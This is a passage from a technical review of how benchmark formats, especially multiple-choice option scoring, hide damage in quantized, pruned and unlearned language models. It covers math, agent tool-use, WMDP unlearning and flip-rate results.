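Model size therefore explains much of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Models with 7 billion parameters or more lost between 0.4 and 4.7 points, and von Rad and colleagues' loss of about eight points on MATH-500 with 4-bit AWQ is high for a model of that size. Precision also matters, since none of the Qwen2.5 or LLaMA models lost more than half a point on MATH with 8-bit SmoothQuant.

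Accuracy fell more on harder problems, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. With AWQ, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH. LLaMA-3.1-8B solved nine of 90 AIME problems before quantization, one with AWQ and five with GPTQ, although numbers this small are only suggestive.

Model size and test difficulty can't explain all the differences in accuracy loss. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 18 points on MATH with 4-bit AWQ, while Liu and colleagues' reasoning model of the same size lost an average of 1.4 points across five tests, including AIME. The reasoning model writes far longer solutions, which may give it more chances to correct a mistake. The two groups' different quantization setups could also contribute, and neither study tests which explanation is right.

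This study's most useful comparison for seeing what multiple choice hides covers the four Qwen2.5 models on other benchmarks. On average, 4-bit quantization lowered their scores by 2.4 to 3.6 points on four multiple-choice tests, 6.8 points on GSM8K and 10.6 on MATH. The two smallest models account for much of this loss. The 7B model lost about 0.6 points on the multiple-choice tests and 2.8 on MATH, a real but small difference. IFEval also requires written answers, but the average loss there was only 2.6 points, so the losses were more closely associated with mathematics than with writing out an answer.

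Li and colleagues also looked for the first wrong step in each failed solution. Five language models judged the errors, and people settled disagreements. Calculation mistakes made up 13% of the original models' first errors, compared with about 20% for models with 4-bit weights on problems that only the quantized model got wrong. The share of errors from choosing or applying the wrong method rose from about 12% to 16%. Li and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly harms procedure and calculation, but misunderstanding the problem remained the most common error in both groups, at about 60%. The two groups also contain different problems, because the quantized group includes only those that the original model could solve, so the shift in shares is weak evidence about which ability rounding damages.

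### Finding the answer and then losing it

At 3 bits, some models also write much longer chains of thought. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, 3-bit AWQ cut the 1.5B reasoning model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. This is close to a worst case. With 3-bit GPTQ, the same model scored 71.6% and averaged 6,800 tokens. With 3-bit AWQ, the 14B model lost only 1.6 points, and its average rose from 3,700 tokens to 4,300.

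The small model got 265 of the 500 problems wrong, up from 72. GPT-5 sorted these errors into types, using instructions that the researchers had refined until its labels matched human labels over 95% of the time. In 139 cases, up from 19, the model had reached the right answer at some point but did not give it as its final answer. Instead it questioned its own assumptions or started on another approach. These cases made up 120 of the 193 additional errors, so the damage doesn't look like a simple loss of mathematical ability.

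A model that considers many candidates will sometimes reach the right answer by luck without knowing it is right, and only a judge with the answer key can identify it. In an experiment that gives better evidence, the researchers lowered the logits of 50 tokens that express hesitation, such as "Wait" and "maybe", every time the model chose a token. Its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, its reasoning shortened to 12,900 tokens, and the number of correct answers it abandoned fell from 139 to 58. Lowering the logits of 50 random tokens had little effect.

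So the 3-bit model could solve many more problems than its score indicated, much as the pruned model in Wen and colleagues' experiment could often produce the right answer in at least one of ten samples. But the study reports results for the adjustment strength that worked best in each setting, which makes the gain look larger. Even then, accuracy stayed 24 points below the original model's, so hesitation explains at most part of the damage.

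GPQA-Diamond would have been a poor test of this damage. The small model's score fell only 5 points, from 30.8% to 25.8%, because it started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### What a short generation limit hides

Most evaluators set a maximum number of tokens for each answer. A limit of 4,000 would have hidden the increase in the small model's reasoning from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. It would also have cut off many of the original model's solutions, lowering the score that the quantized version is compared with.

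Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested this effect at 2 bits in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, running Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond with limits of roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The original model became more accurate as the limit rose. The 2-bit version wrote far more, but its accuracy barely changed, and a growing share of its text came after it had already produced a usable answer. The shorter limits therefore hid part of the loss in accuracy and most of the extra text.

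With the full limit, the damage depended heavily on the model and the test.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-32B, original | 2-bit | Qwen3-8B, original | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 95.2 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 75.6 |
| WinoGrande | 88.5 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 52.4 |
| GSM8K | 95.8 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 52.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.2 | 42.9 | 59.1 | 17.2 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 92.4 | 17.2 |

ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, but here the models reasoned in writing before they chose, and having a list of options did not keep their scores from falling. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B scored 17.2% on GPQA, well below chance. It finished its reasoning in only 31% of its attempts, and an unfinished attempt can't earn points by guessing. When a test instead compares the model's scores for each option, every question gets an answer, so missing answers can't pull the result below chance.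 A benchmark's sensitivity to damage can therefore change greatly when the model has to write before choosing.

The larger model's results are also evidence against a simple rule that lower precision harms long tasks but not short ones. The model kept 97% of its GSM8K score but only 71% of its above-chance score on WinoGrande, where the task is just to choose which of two words fits a sentence. On WinoGrande it almost always finished its reasoning but reached the wrong answer more often. GSM8K may have been so easy for a model of this size that it could lose some ability without its score falling much.

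Alimaskina and colleagues gave the 2-bit model a short plan written by the original model. This resembles giving a damaged model a correct start to see whether it can continue. On MATH-500, the plan raised the 2-bit Qwen3-32B's score from 65.0% to 80.6%, which suggests that the model could still carry out many steps once it had a sound outline. The plan made almost no difference on WinoGrande and none on the 2026 AIME problems, where the 2-bit model stayed at 16.7% while the original scored 70%.

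The researchers also built a detector for repeated text. If the 2-bit model had given an answer before it began to repeat itself, the program accepted that answer. If not, the original model started the problem over. Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 rose from 17.2% to 74.2%, but the original model solved some of the problems, so the higher score does not measure what the 2-bit model can do.

Long, repetitive output can also cancel the speed gained from quantization. Alimaskina and colleagues found that the 2-bit Qwen3-8B generated tokens 1.6 times as fast as the original. But they estimate that the 2-bit models, handling one request at a time, took more than four times as long as the originals in the group of tests where reasoning became unstable without collapsing entirely.

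### Retention for answers of different lengths

If errors build up as a model writes, retention should fall as answers get longer. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) reported results that fit this pattern. They quantized Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits per weight, by storing some weights in 4 bits and limiting the others to three values. With plain rounding, all six versions scored zero on every written test.

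Chen and colleagues then distilled the original model into each rounded one, using a fixed collection of texts. The next table shows how much of the original score this recovered, averaged over the six versions. The lengths refer to the original models' answers.

| Test | Length of answer | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Nine option-scored tests | nothing written | 86% |
| MBPP (short programs) | about 130 tokens | 59% |
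| GSM8K | about 130 tokens | 56% |
| MATH-500 | about 410 tokens | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition problems) | about 3,200 tokens | 16% |

The first row overstates what the distilled models kept. Before distillation, when the models solved none of the written problems, they averaged about 35% on the nine option-scored tests, which is roughly what guessing would give. If retention on those tests is measured from that 35% instead of from zero, it is about 60%, almost the same as on GSM8K and MBPP. Guessing therefore explains most of the apparent gap between choosing an option and writing a short solution. It doesn't explain the further drop on MATH-500 and AMC23, because guessing gains almost nothing on either.

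Chen and colleagues also compared their approach with other quantization methods on Qwen3-1.7B. At about two bits, models quantized without distillation scored zero on both programming tests but retained 67–80% of the original model's score on the option-scored tests. Chen and colleagues interpret this as surviving knowledge. However, a model that only guessed would have retained about 65%, so the weakest of these methods preserved almost nothing that the option-scored tests could measure.

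The trend across the written tests could reflect difficulty rather than length, because MATH-500 problems are harder than GSM8K problems and AMC23 problems are harder still. AMC23 scores are also noisy, since the test has only 40 problems and the smallest model originally scored 7.8%. MBPP and GSM8K are better evidence for the role of length because they require different skills but similar amounts of text, and retention was nearly equal on the two.

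The generated text provides more direct evidence. On 200 MATH-500 problems, 95% of the solutions from the 2.79-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B hit the generation limit, compared with 27% for the original. About 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% for the original. On the shorter GSM8K problems, 32% hit the limit, compared with 5%. The two models stopped at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens, and the difference appeared later.

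Chen and colleagues suspected that ordinary distillation failed because it never trained the rounded model to continue from its own mistakes. They added a second stage, called on-policy distillation, in which the rounded model wrote its own solutions and a full-precision model rated each token. The training also rewarded correct final answers. For Qwen3-1.7B at 2.79 bits, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 20% to 46%, close to the original's 54%. Ordinary distillation on the same problems, for the same number of additional steps, raised it only to 23%. The new method did better in all 16 such comparisons.

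This supports the idea that a quantized model goes wrong when continuing from its own output, because training on that output repaired so much of the damage. But the new method also rewarded correct answers, which the other method did not, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary training in mathematics. The smallest model scored 43.1% on GSM8K after this training, slightly above its 41.6% before quantization, so the training evidently did more than restore lost ability.

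### Agents that recover from their mistakes

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a program that looks up a customer's account, and reading the results. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* that agent benchmarks can hide damage too, even though they require the model to write a great deal.

A study compared agents with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Success was judged by the final state of the customer's records and similar checks. The study covered ten combinations of model and subject area, with about 456 conversations for each version. None of the 4-bit agents had a significantly different success rate from its original.

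The tool calls of Gemma-4-31B on telecom support requests told a different story.

| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to a tool the agent doesn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations ended by too many errors | 5 | 46 |

Nearly all the invalid calls were to real tools that belonged to the customer, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone. The original model already made this mistake, and the 4-bit version made it about 2.5 times as often. Of the 4-bit version's 1,646 invalid calls, only three were to a tool that the original had never called. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding mostly changes decisions where the right choice was only slightly ahead, which matches the role of narrow leads in Du and colleagues' work on decoding.

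The success rate barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. Both versions succeeded in 55% of conversations with at least one failed call. The 4-bit agent made more mistakes but had enough attempts to recover from many of them. To estimate the effect of a stricter limit, Jang and colleagues used the logs to count only the successful conversations that had fewer failed calls.

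| Failed calls allowed | Gap between 16-bit and 4-bit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 16.7 points |

The gap is 15.4 points wider at a limit of two than at a limit of ten. It is also about 13 times as wide, but that ratio is imprecise because the gap at a limit of ten is only 1.3 points, which is less than the 1.5 points by which the average score moved when Jang and colleagues repeated a run. The increase in points is therefore a safer way to describe the result.

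It also comes from only one of the ten combinations. In the other nine, lowering the limit widened the gap by at most 0.2 points. This would be expected if the limit hides damage only where damage exists, but it leaves a single positive example. The figures are also projections, because nobody ran the agents under the lower limit. An agent might behave differently if it were told that a third mistake would end the conversation.

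A change to the prompt gives some independent support. Jang and colleagues instructed the agent to diagnose any failed call and try a corrected one. With the 4-bit Gemma model, invalid calls fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and successful conversations rose from 65.4% to 71.3%. Of the five telecom models they tested this way, only the 4-bit version of Gemma improved significantly.

Before this study, Dong and colleagues (2025) evaluated quantized and pruned models in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* According to Jang and colleagues, Dong's team reported how individual agent skills declined, but scored isolated steps or overall accuracy. Such scores can show that a skill has weakened, but not whether an agent in a live conversation makes more mistakes and then recovers from them.

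However, a stricter test may not reveal a loss at 4 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models on 67 tool-use tasks with mostly Polish instructions and English tool names. The grading was much stricter than in τ²-bench because a single malformed step failed the task, even if the model recovered and finished it.

| Tasks passed (%) | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
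|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |

Prejzner had expected tool use to deteriorate earlier than general ability as precision fell. None of the three models showed a steady early decline in tool use, and all three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. Bielik-11B did worse at 4 bits than at 3, but the difference was not statistically significant once Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 67 tasks, the test could easily miss a loss of several points. The study also has no 16-bit baseline and no measure of general ability, so it can't show whether ordinary benchmarks would have missed the damage.

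The models failed differently at 2 bits. Bielik-Minitron-7B tended to produce long, unsuccessful attempts, whereas Bielik-11B often answered without using any tool. In 37 of its 64 failures, Bielik-11B gave a well-formed answer at the first step, nearly always with an invented temperature, forecast or alert. Fifteen of those answers repeated 7.5°C, the temperature from an example in the instructions. A check for repetition or excessive length would have missed these failures.

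A grading flaw also nearly led Prejzner to a different conclusion. In an early version of the test, some correct answers were decimals such as 7.76, and the grader rejected answers from models that had sensibly rounded an intermediate result. On those scores, the collapse seemed to begin between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner chose numbers that rounding could not affect, the apparent loss at 3 bits was no longer significant.

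## Removing knowledge on purpose

Pruning and quantization damage a model by accident, so a lower test score afterwards is undesirable. With unlearning, the developer wants a low score on questions about the removed knowledge and unchanged scores on everything else. This makes multiple-choice tests riskier to rely on, because a model that has stopped working altogether still scores about 25% on four-option questions, the same score the developer wants on the questions about the removed knowledge.

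### How unlearning changes a model

Unlearning uses two collections of text. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set contains ordinary text that stands for everything the model should keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a conference paper that first circulated in October 2025, write the usual training objective as

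total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

Training minimizes this total. The retain loss rises when the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of that loss relative to the forget loss. Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families by their forget loss.

One family pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. Its simplest member, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and makes the forget text less probable at every step, with nothing to tell it when to stop. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. For a response y, its forget loss works out as

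(2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = new probability of y / original probability of y

The push to lower y's log-probability is then 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the push is 1, the same as in gradient ascent, and it weakens slowly as y becomes less probable. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used a β of 0.1. At that value, the push still has 67% of its initial strength when y is a thousand times less probable than at the start. NPO can therefore keep suppressing text long after the model has stopped writing it.

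Methods in the second family scramble the model's hidden states. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random vector u and trains the model so that its hidden state h(x) at a middle layer, when it reads forget text x, moves towards a fixed multiple of u:

forget loss = average of |h(x) − c·u|²

Later layers then receive a signal that has nothing to do with the topic.

The third family trains the model to refuse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains models on preferences between pairs of answers, can be used for this by labeling "I don't know" as the better answer and the original answer as the worse one. Unlike NPO and RMU, DPO gives the model a specific replacement answer.

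### WMDP and the 25% target

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the usual test for hazardous knowledge, has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). The biology questions cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Researchers normally grade WMDP by option scoring, according to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026). *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the usual standard for successful unlearning as a WMDP score close to the 25% expected from guessing and an MMLU score close to the original model's.

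The 25% target assumes that every question tests hazardous knowledge from the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) checked this by searching the forget texts for long words from each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method that removed only what the forget set contains should therefore still score well above 25% on cybersecurity.

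Some of the questions aren't dangerous either. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score about 30%, or about 37% if it answered all 20 correctly. So a cybersecurity score of 25% may mean that a method removed too much.

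A separate problem is that a model can use hints in the options to answer questions it knows nothing about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a version of the biology test without these hints, with 868 questions, about two thirds of the original number. They also made a fill-in version. A fill-in test removes the answer letters, but if the grader still compares the probabilities of several ready-made answers, the test can't show whether the model can write one.

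### Wrong letters from a model that writes nonsense

Fan and colleagues applied all twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They recorded option scores on WMDP and also had the models write answers to the same questions. They graded the written answers with entailment scoring, which measures whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference answer, however it is worded. If the reference were "Chlorophyll makes plants green", the answer "The green pigment in leaves is chlorophyll" should pass. The prompts included a few sample answers to show the expected form.

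| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Entailment score on WMDP | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 100% |
| ELM | 0.38 | 54% |
| RMU | 0.16 | 23% |
| NPO | 0.02 | 3% |

ELM is one of the methods that train models to refuse. It trains the model to answer as the original model would if prompted to play a novice.

Under option scoring, NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27%, so both seemed to have removed nearly all the targeted knowledge. But the RMU model's written answers still earned almost a quarter of the original model's entailment score. A developer who looked only at the RMU model's WMDP score would have thought the removal was more complete than it was.

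An entailment grader fails nonsense just as it fails an honest "I don't know", so NPO's score of 0.02, which looks much better, could reflect either. Fan and colleagues give an example in which the NPO and RMU models were asked a question about the removed subject. Both picked option D, which was wrong, and a grader would count that as successful forgetting. When they had to write an answer, both produced meaningless text.

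Fan and colleagues' analysis of the logits helps explain how a model in this state can still choose a letter. They found that NPO lowers the WMDP score by making the logits collapse. Suppose the letters A to D had logits of 11, 12, 16 and 11 before unlearning, and 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 afterwards. The original model clearly prefers C. The unlearned model has almost no preference, but the grader records D because its logit is slightly higher. If such small differences are unrelated to the question, the right letter will have the highest logit about a quarter of the time, and the model will meet the 25% target. But collapsed logits give the model little basis for choosing words when it has to write a sentence.

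Adding a fifth option can show that a model with accuracy near 25% isn't simply guessing. *Leak@k* (2025) added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to the WMDP biology questions and scored the full text of every option. The original model chose the new option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The NPO result may only mean that NPO had made every biological phrase so improbable that any ordinary sentence would have scored higher, not that the model was admitting ignorance. The NPO model also often wrote gibberish, which supports this explanation.

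### Did MMLU miss the damage?

Fan and colleagues argue that MMLU alone can't show whether a model's other abilities survived. In their main comparison, NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on GSM8K and IFEval, which require written answers.

Their own figures weaken this claim for Llama. In a separate quantization table, the NPO model scores 46% on MMLU before being quantized, and the RMU model scores 60%. The settings appear to match, since both results come from WMDP unlearning and those experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gap is probably less visible in the main comparison because MMLU is averaged there with TruthfulQA and MathQA, so a 14-point difference on MMLU moves the average by less than 5 points.

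In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) measured the same Llama model at 65.1% on MMLU, which gives a rough reference point for its score before unlearning. Relative to that reference, NPO kept about 52% of the model's above-chance score and RMU about 87%. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have noticed that something had gone wrong with NPO.

Doshi and Stickland also found a case where the damage was about equal in both formats. They used LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to make Llama unlearn WMDP biology. Llama's MMLU score fell to 51.2%, leaving 65% of its original margin above chance. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates a model as a chatbot, fell from 8.07 to 5.17, or 64% of the original.

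MMLU can even make an unlearned model look worse than it is. In Fan and colleagues' tests, models unlearned with DPO scored close to the original model on GSM8K and IFEval. But their MMLU scores were not clearly better than those from the methods in NPO's family, which gave DPO a reputation for being just as harmful.

The strongest evidence for Fan and colleagues' claim comes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

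| Qwen2.5-14B | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, option scoring | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, entailment score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval | 14% | 45% |

A developer who saw only the multiple-choice results would have had little reason to prefer one model to the other. NPO nearly matched RMU on MathQA but scored zero on GSM8K, and the subject can't be the reason because both benchmarks test mathematics.

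The NPO model's entailment score of 0.28 is harder to explain. If the model could no longer write at all, that score should be near zero, as it was for Llama. Perhaps it could still produce a short answer after seeing sample answers in the prompt but broke down over a longer solution. Grouping its GSM8K outputs by length would test this.

### The same questions, chosen and written

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA2*, found the same pattern with gradient ascent and with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The next table shows their results for Zephyr-7B. The TruthfulQA column uses entailment scoring. For the last column, they put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and graded only the MMLU answer.

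| Zephyr-7B (%) | WMDP biology | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| GradDiff | 27.6 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 35.7 | 42.2 |

Plain gradient ascent reduced the model's MMLU score to about the level of guessing, so the collapse was visible on that benchmark. MMLU showed little of the collapse after GradDiff, when the model kept 78% of its above-chance MMLU score but its TruthfulQA score fell to zero. The gap was smaller in Qwen3-8B, which kept 59% of its above-chance MMLU score and 34% of its TruthfulQA score after GradDiff.

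Ling and colleagues also came close to a paired experiment. They took MMLU questions with some forget-related content mixed in and graded the answers in both formats. GradDiff models picked the right option 47.3% of the time with Zephyr and 49.2% with Qwen3-8B. On 500 of these questions, a GradDiff model's written answers had no overlap with the right answers, while the original model had a low overlap score of 15.00.

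The log-probability of the full correct answer averaged −3.52 for the original model and −673 for GradDiff. A log-probability of −673 corresponds to odds of about one in 10^292. Option scoring doesn't measure this drop because it depends only on which option scores highest. Wen and colleagues found that after pruning, the right answer was usually a few places down the ranking, where ten random samples could often recover it, but sampling would not recover an answer at GradDiff's odds.

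### Multiple-choice questions near the removed topic

The last column of the table shows that option scoring can detect damage if the questions follow text that triggers it. On ordinary MMLU questions, RMU seemed almost harmless. When a WMDP question came first, the RMU model's accuracy dropped to 29.5%, close to guessing, although the MMLU questions and answers were the same. The original model lost only about two points.

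In one example, Ling and colleagues asked what pigment makes plants green. The RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll, but when a preface mentioning biosecurity was added before the question, it wrote "This is a saaaa". The gradient-ascent model wrote only "The" and a string of punctuation marks and symbols, even without the preface.

This fits how RMU works. Its training pushes the model's hidden states towards a random vector when the model reads text like the forget set, and a few words in a preface may trigger this. MMLU questions rarely contain such words, so a good MMLU score is little evidence that the model will still reason well when a biology student mentions a pathogen before asking something harmless.

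Ling and colleagues' own method, RA², moves the hidden states towards those of nearby harmless text instead of towards a random vector. It did better with the WMDP question in front (42.2%) but was still well below the original model. Ling and colleagues also made this comparison themselves, on tests they selected to show this weakness.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on the biology topics that WMDP covers. The resulting models are examples of real ignorance. They did badly on WMDP biology but showed no loss of unrelated abilities, so a model that has never learned a subject can still write normally. Ling and colleagues used a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart as references on 3,000 MMLU questions preceded by WMDP questions. Of the unlearning methods they compared, RA² gave answer probabilities closest to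 those of the two references.

### A hundred removal requests

People may ask a developer to delete their personal data at any time, so a model may go through unlearning repeatedly. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested repeated unlearning on two models that read both images and text. They first trained the models on medical reports and labor contracts for invented people, then made 100 removal requests in a row, each covering seven of those people.

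After ten requests to remove people using gradient ascent, LLaVA-1.5-7B seemed to have forgotten the latest ones perfectly, with 0.0% accuracy on image questions about them. But its accuracy on people it was supposed to remember had dropped to 17.0%, from 55.9% after the first request. On a general test of image questions, its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 23.0%, and to 0.7% after 20 requests.

ICU-Bench's questions about the invented people are mostly multiple choice, yet some scores are far below chance. The models apparently had to write down their choice, which a collapsed model can't do. Option scoring would have given the same model a score near chance, making the collapse harder to see.

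Wang, Mei and the others also had a language model rate the readability of the answers from 0 (garbled) to 2 (fluent), regardless of whether they were correct. This makes up for the main weakness of entailment scoring, because it distinguishes a model that lacks the knowledge from one that can't produce readable text. The ratings below are for 100 requests.

| Method | Readability, people to forget | Readability, people to keep |
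|---|---|---|
| MANU | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| KL-Min | 0.37 | 1.84 |
| MMUnlearner | 1.80 | 1.83 |

MANU damaged the model's writing in general, while KL-Min damaged mainly its writing about the people it was supposed to forget. MMUnlearner kept the writing fluent, but information it had removed earlier tended to come back as removal requests continued. None of the methods achieved stable memory, lasting removal and readable text at once.

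### Written answers can mislead too

A model can also retain knowledge that its written answers suggest it has lost. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods for removing knowledge on questions about invented authors. After one version of DPO, a model's answers overlapped with the right ones by 36.6%, slightly less than the 39.6% for a model never trained on the authors. But it still assigned the right answers an average probability of 87.1% per token, compared with 14.6% for the other model.

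The two results are compatible because a refusal only has to be more likely than the correct answer at the first token. Suppose a model gives the first token of a 20-token correct answer a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.98. It will almost always start a refusal instead, yet the geometric mean probability per token is still about 87%. The model has learned not to begin the answer, but it could still finish it if the first token were supplied.

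The study also tested questions that approach the same fact from another direction. If a model has unlearned who Prince Charles's son is, it shouldn't be able to give the son's birthday either. All the methods struggled greatly to make models forget the answers to such questions. The study concludes that unlearning usually removes only the exact wording it was trained on, but some of its results don't fit this. After gradient ascent on 5% of the author data, answers overlapped with the right ones by 73% on the original questions and by only 46% on rephrased ones. The models had forgotten little in the first place, perhaps because the researchers adjusted the training to keep them useful.

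*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. It used three ways of drawing out unlearned knowledge without giving the model any new information. With most of the models and five of the unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, multi-hop questions recovered more of that knowledge than direct ones. The study suggests that the facts around the removed one stay connected and let the model reconstruct it. A low score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, whether the model chooses its answers from a list or writes them itself.

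Fan and colleagues found that removed knowledge can return in a more ordinary way, through training on an unrelated subject. They trained unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The NPO model's WMDP score rose from 36% to 60%, while the RMU model's stayed at 32%. The NPO model must have kept much of the removed knowledge, since it couldn't have learned biology from arithmetic.

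*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) summarizes several studies from 2025, which found that a reasoning model trained to forget only its final answers may still reveal the content in its chain of thought. To measure this on WMDP, *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) used o3-mini to sort each chain of thought into four categories. The method counts any chain that introduces relevant knowledge as a failure, even if the final answer is wrong.

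This catches failures that checking only the final letter would miss, but it can also overcount them. If the prompt lists the options, a model that goes through them one by one will mention the right answer even if it doesn't know which one is right. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims* warns more generally that other factors can distort measurements of what reasoning models have retained.

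### Rounding an unlearned model

Developers often quantize a model after training it, and this can undo unlearning. Unlearning may change many weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.08 to 0.09 and the 4-bit values are 0.05 apart, both numbers round to 0.10 and the change disappears.

Fan and colleagues tested NPO and RMU on MUSE-Books, where the goal is to make a model forget the content of particular books. The scores measure how well the model answers questions about those books and about other material it should keep.

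| MUSE-Books | Books to forget, full precision | Books to forget, 4-bit | Material to keep, full precision | Material to keep, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU | 24.4 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 25.8 |

After NPO, rounding seemed to restore the model's knowledge of the books. RMU seemed to remove that knowledge more effectively at 4 bits, but it also removed more than half of the knowledge the model should have kept, so the lower score on the books probably reflects a weaker model.

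The NPO result may be less alarming than it looks, because some of the apparent return of knowledge may be the model recovering its ability to answer at all. Ling and colleagues report that a model never trained on the books scored 29.2 on the same test, while one trained on them scored 59.4. If the two studies' setups are comparable, the NPO model's score of 2.1 was far below that of a model that had never seen the books, and rounding raised it to about 29.

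Rounding made little difference on WMDP. NPO stayed at 28% on WMDP and 46% on MMLU at every precision. At 4 bits, RMU fell from 27% to 26% on WMDP and from 60% to 56% on MMLU. Ling and colleagues' RA² model changed by at most about two points on either test. Fan and colleagues saw similar trends when they compared entailment scores with GSM8K before and after rounding. The effect seems to depend on what the developer is trying to remove, so tests of an unlearned model at full precision don't establish how a 4-bit copy will behave.

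## Published scores and deployed models

Developers who release a compressed model usually cite benchmark averages that nearly match the original's. But an average can stay the same while many individual results change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes flips. The flip rate is the share of questions whose result changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting these would raise the rate on MMLU by about 43%.

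Dutta and colleagues quantized five chat models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, in up to six ways each. Average scores on seven tests mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, while flip rates reached 13.6%. The highest rate came from Llama-2-7B-chat with 8-bit SmoothQuant, whose MMLU score fell by 2.4 points. In a more typical case, Llama-2-13B-chat with 4-bit GPTQ, the MMLU score fell by only 0.14 points, although 3.3% of the questions went from right to wrong and 3.2% from wrong to right. The gentlest method, which stored only the weights in 8 bits, flipped at most 1.4% of MMLU results.

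Pruning had a similar effect. As the researchers removed more of Llama-2-13B's last layers, flips on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy hardly changed.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

The near-balance between the answers that damage spoils and those it corrects may be surprising, because a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can be corrected only by changing to the one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance with the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's most probable option and the next most probable.

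In Llama-2-70B-chat, the average top margin on MMLU was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance was more likely to change a wrong answer. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Since the original got 63.2% of the questions right, these shares work out as

right answers lost = 63.2% × 5.0% ≈ 3.2% of all questions

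wrong answers changed = 36.8% × 13.2% ≈ 4.9% of all questions

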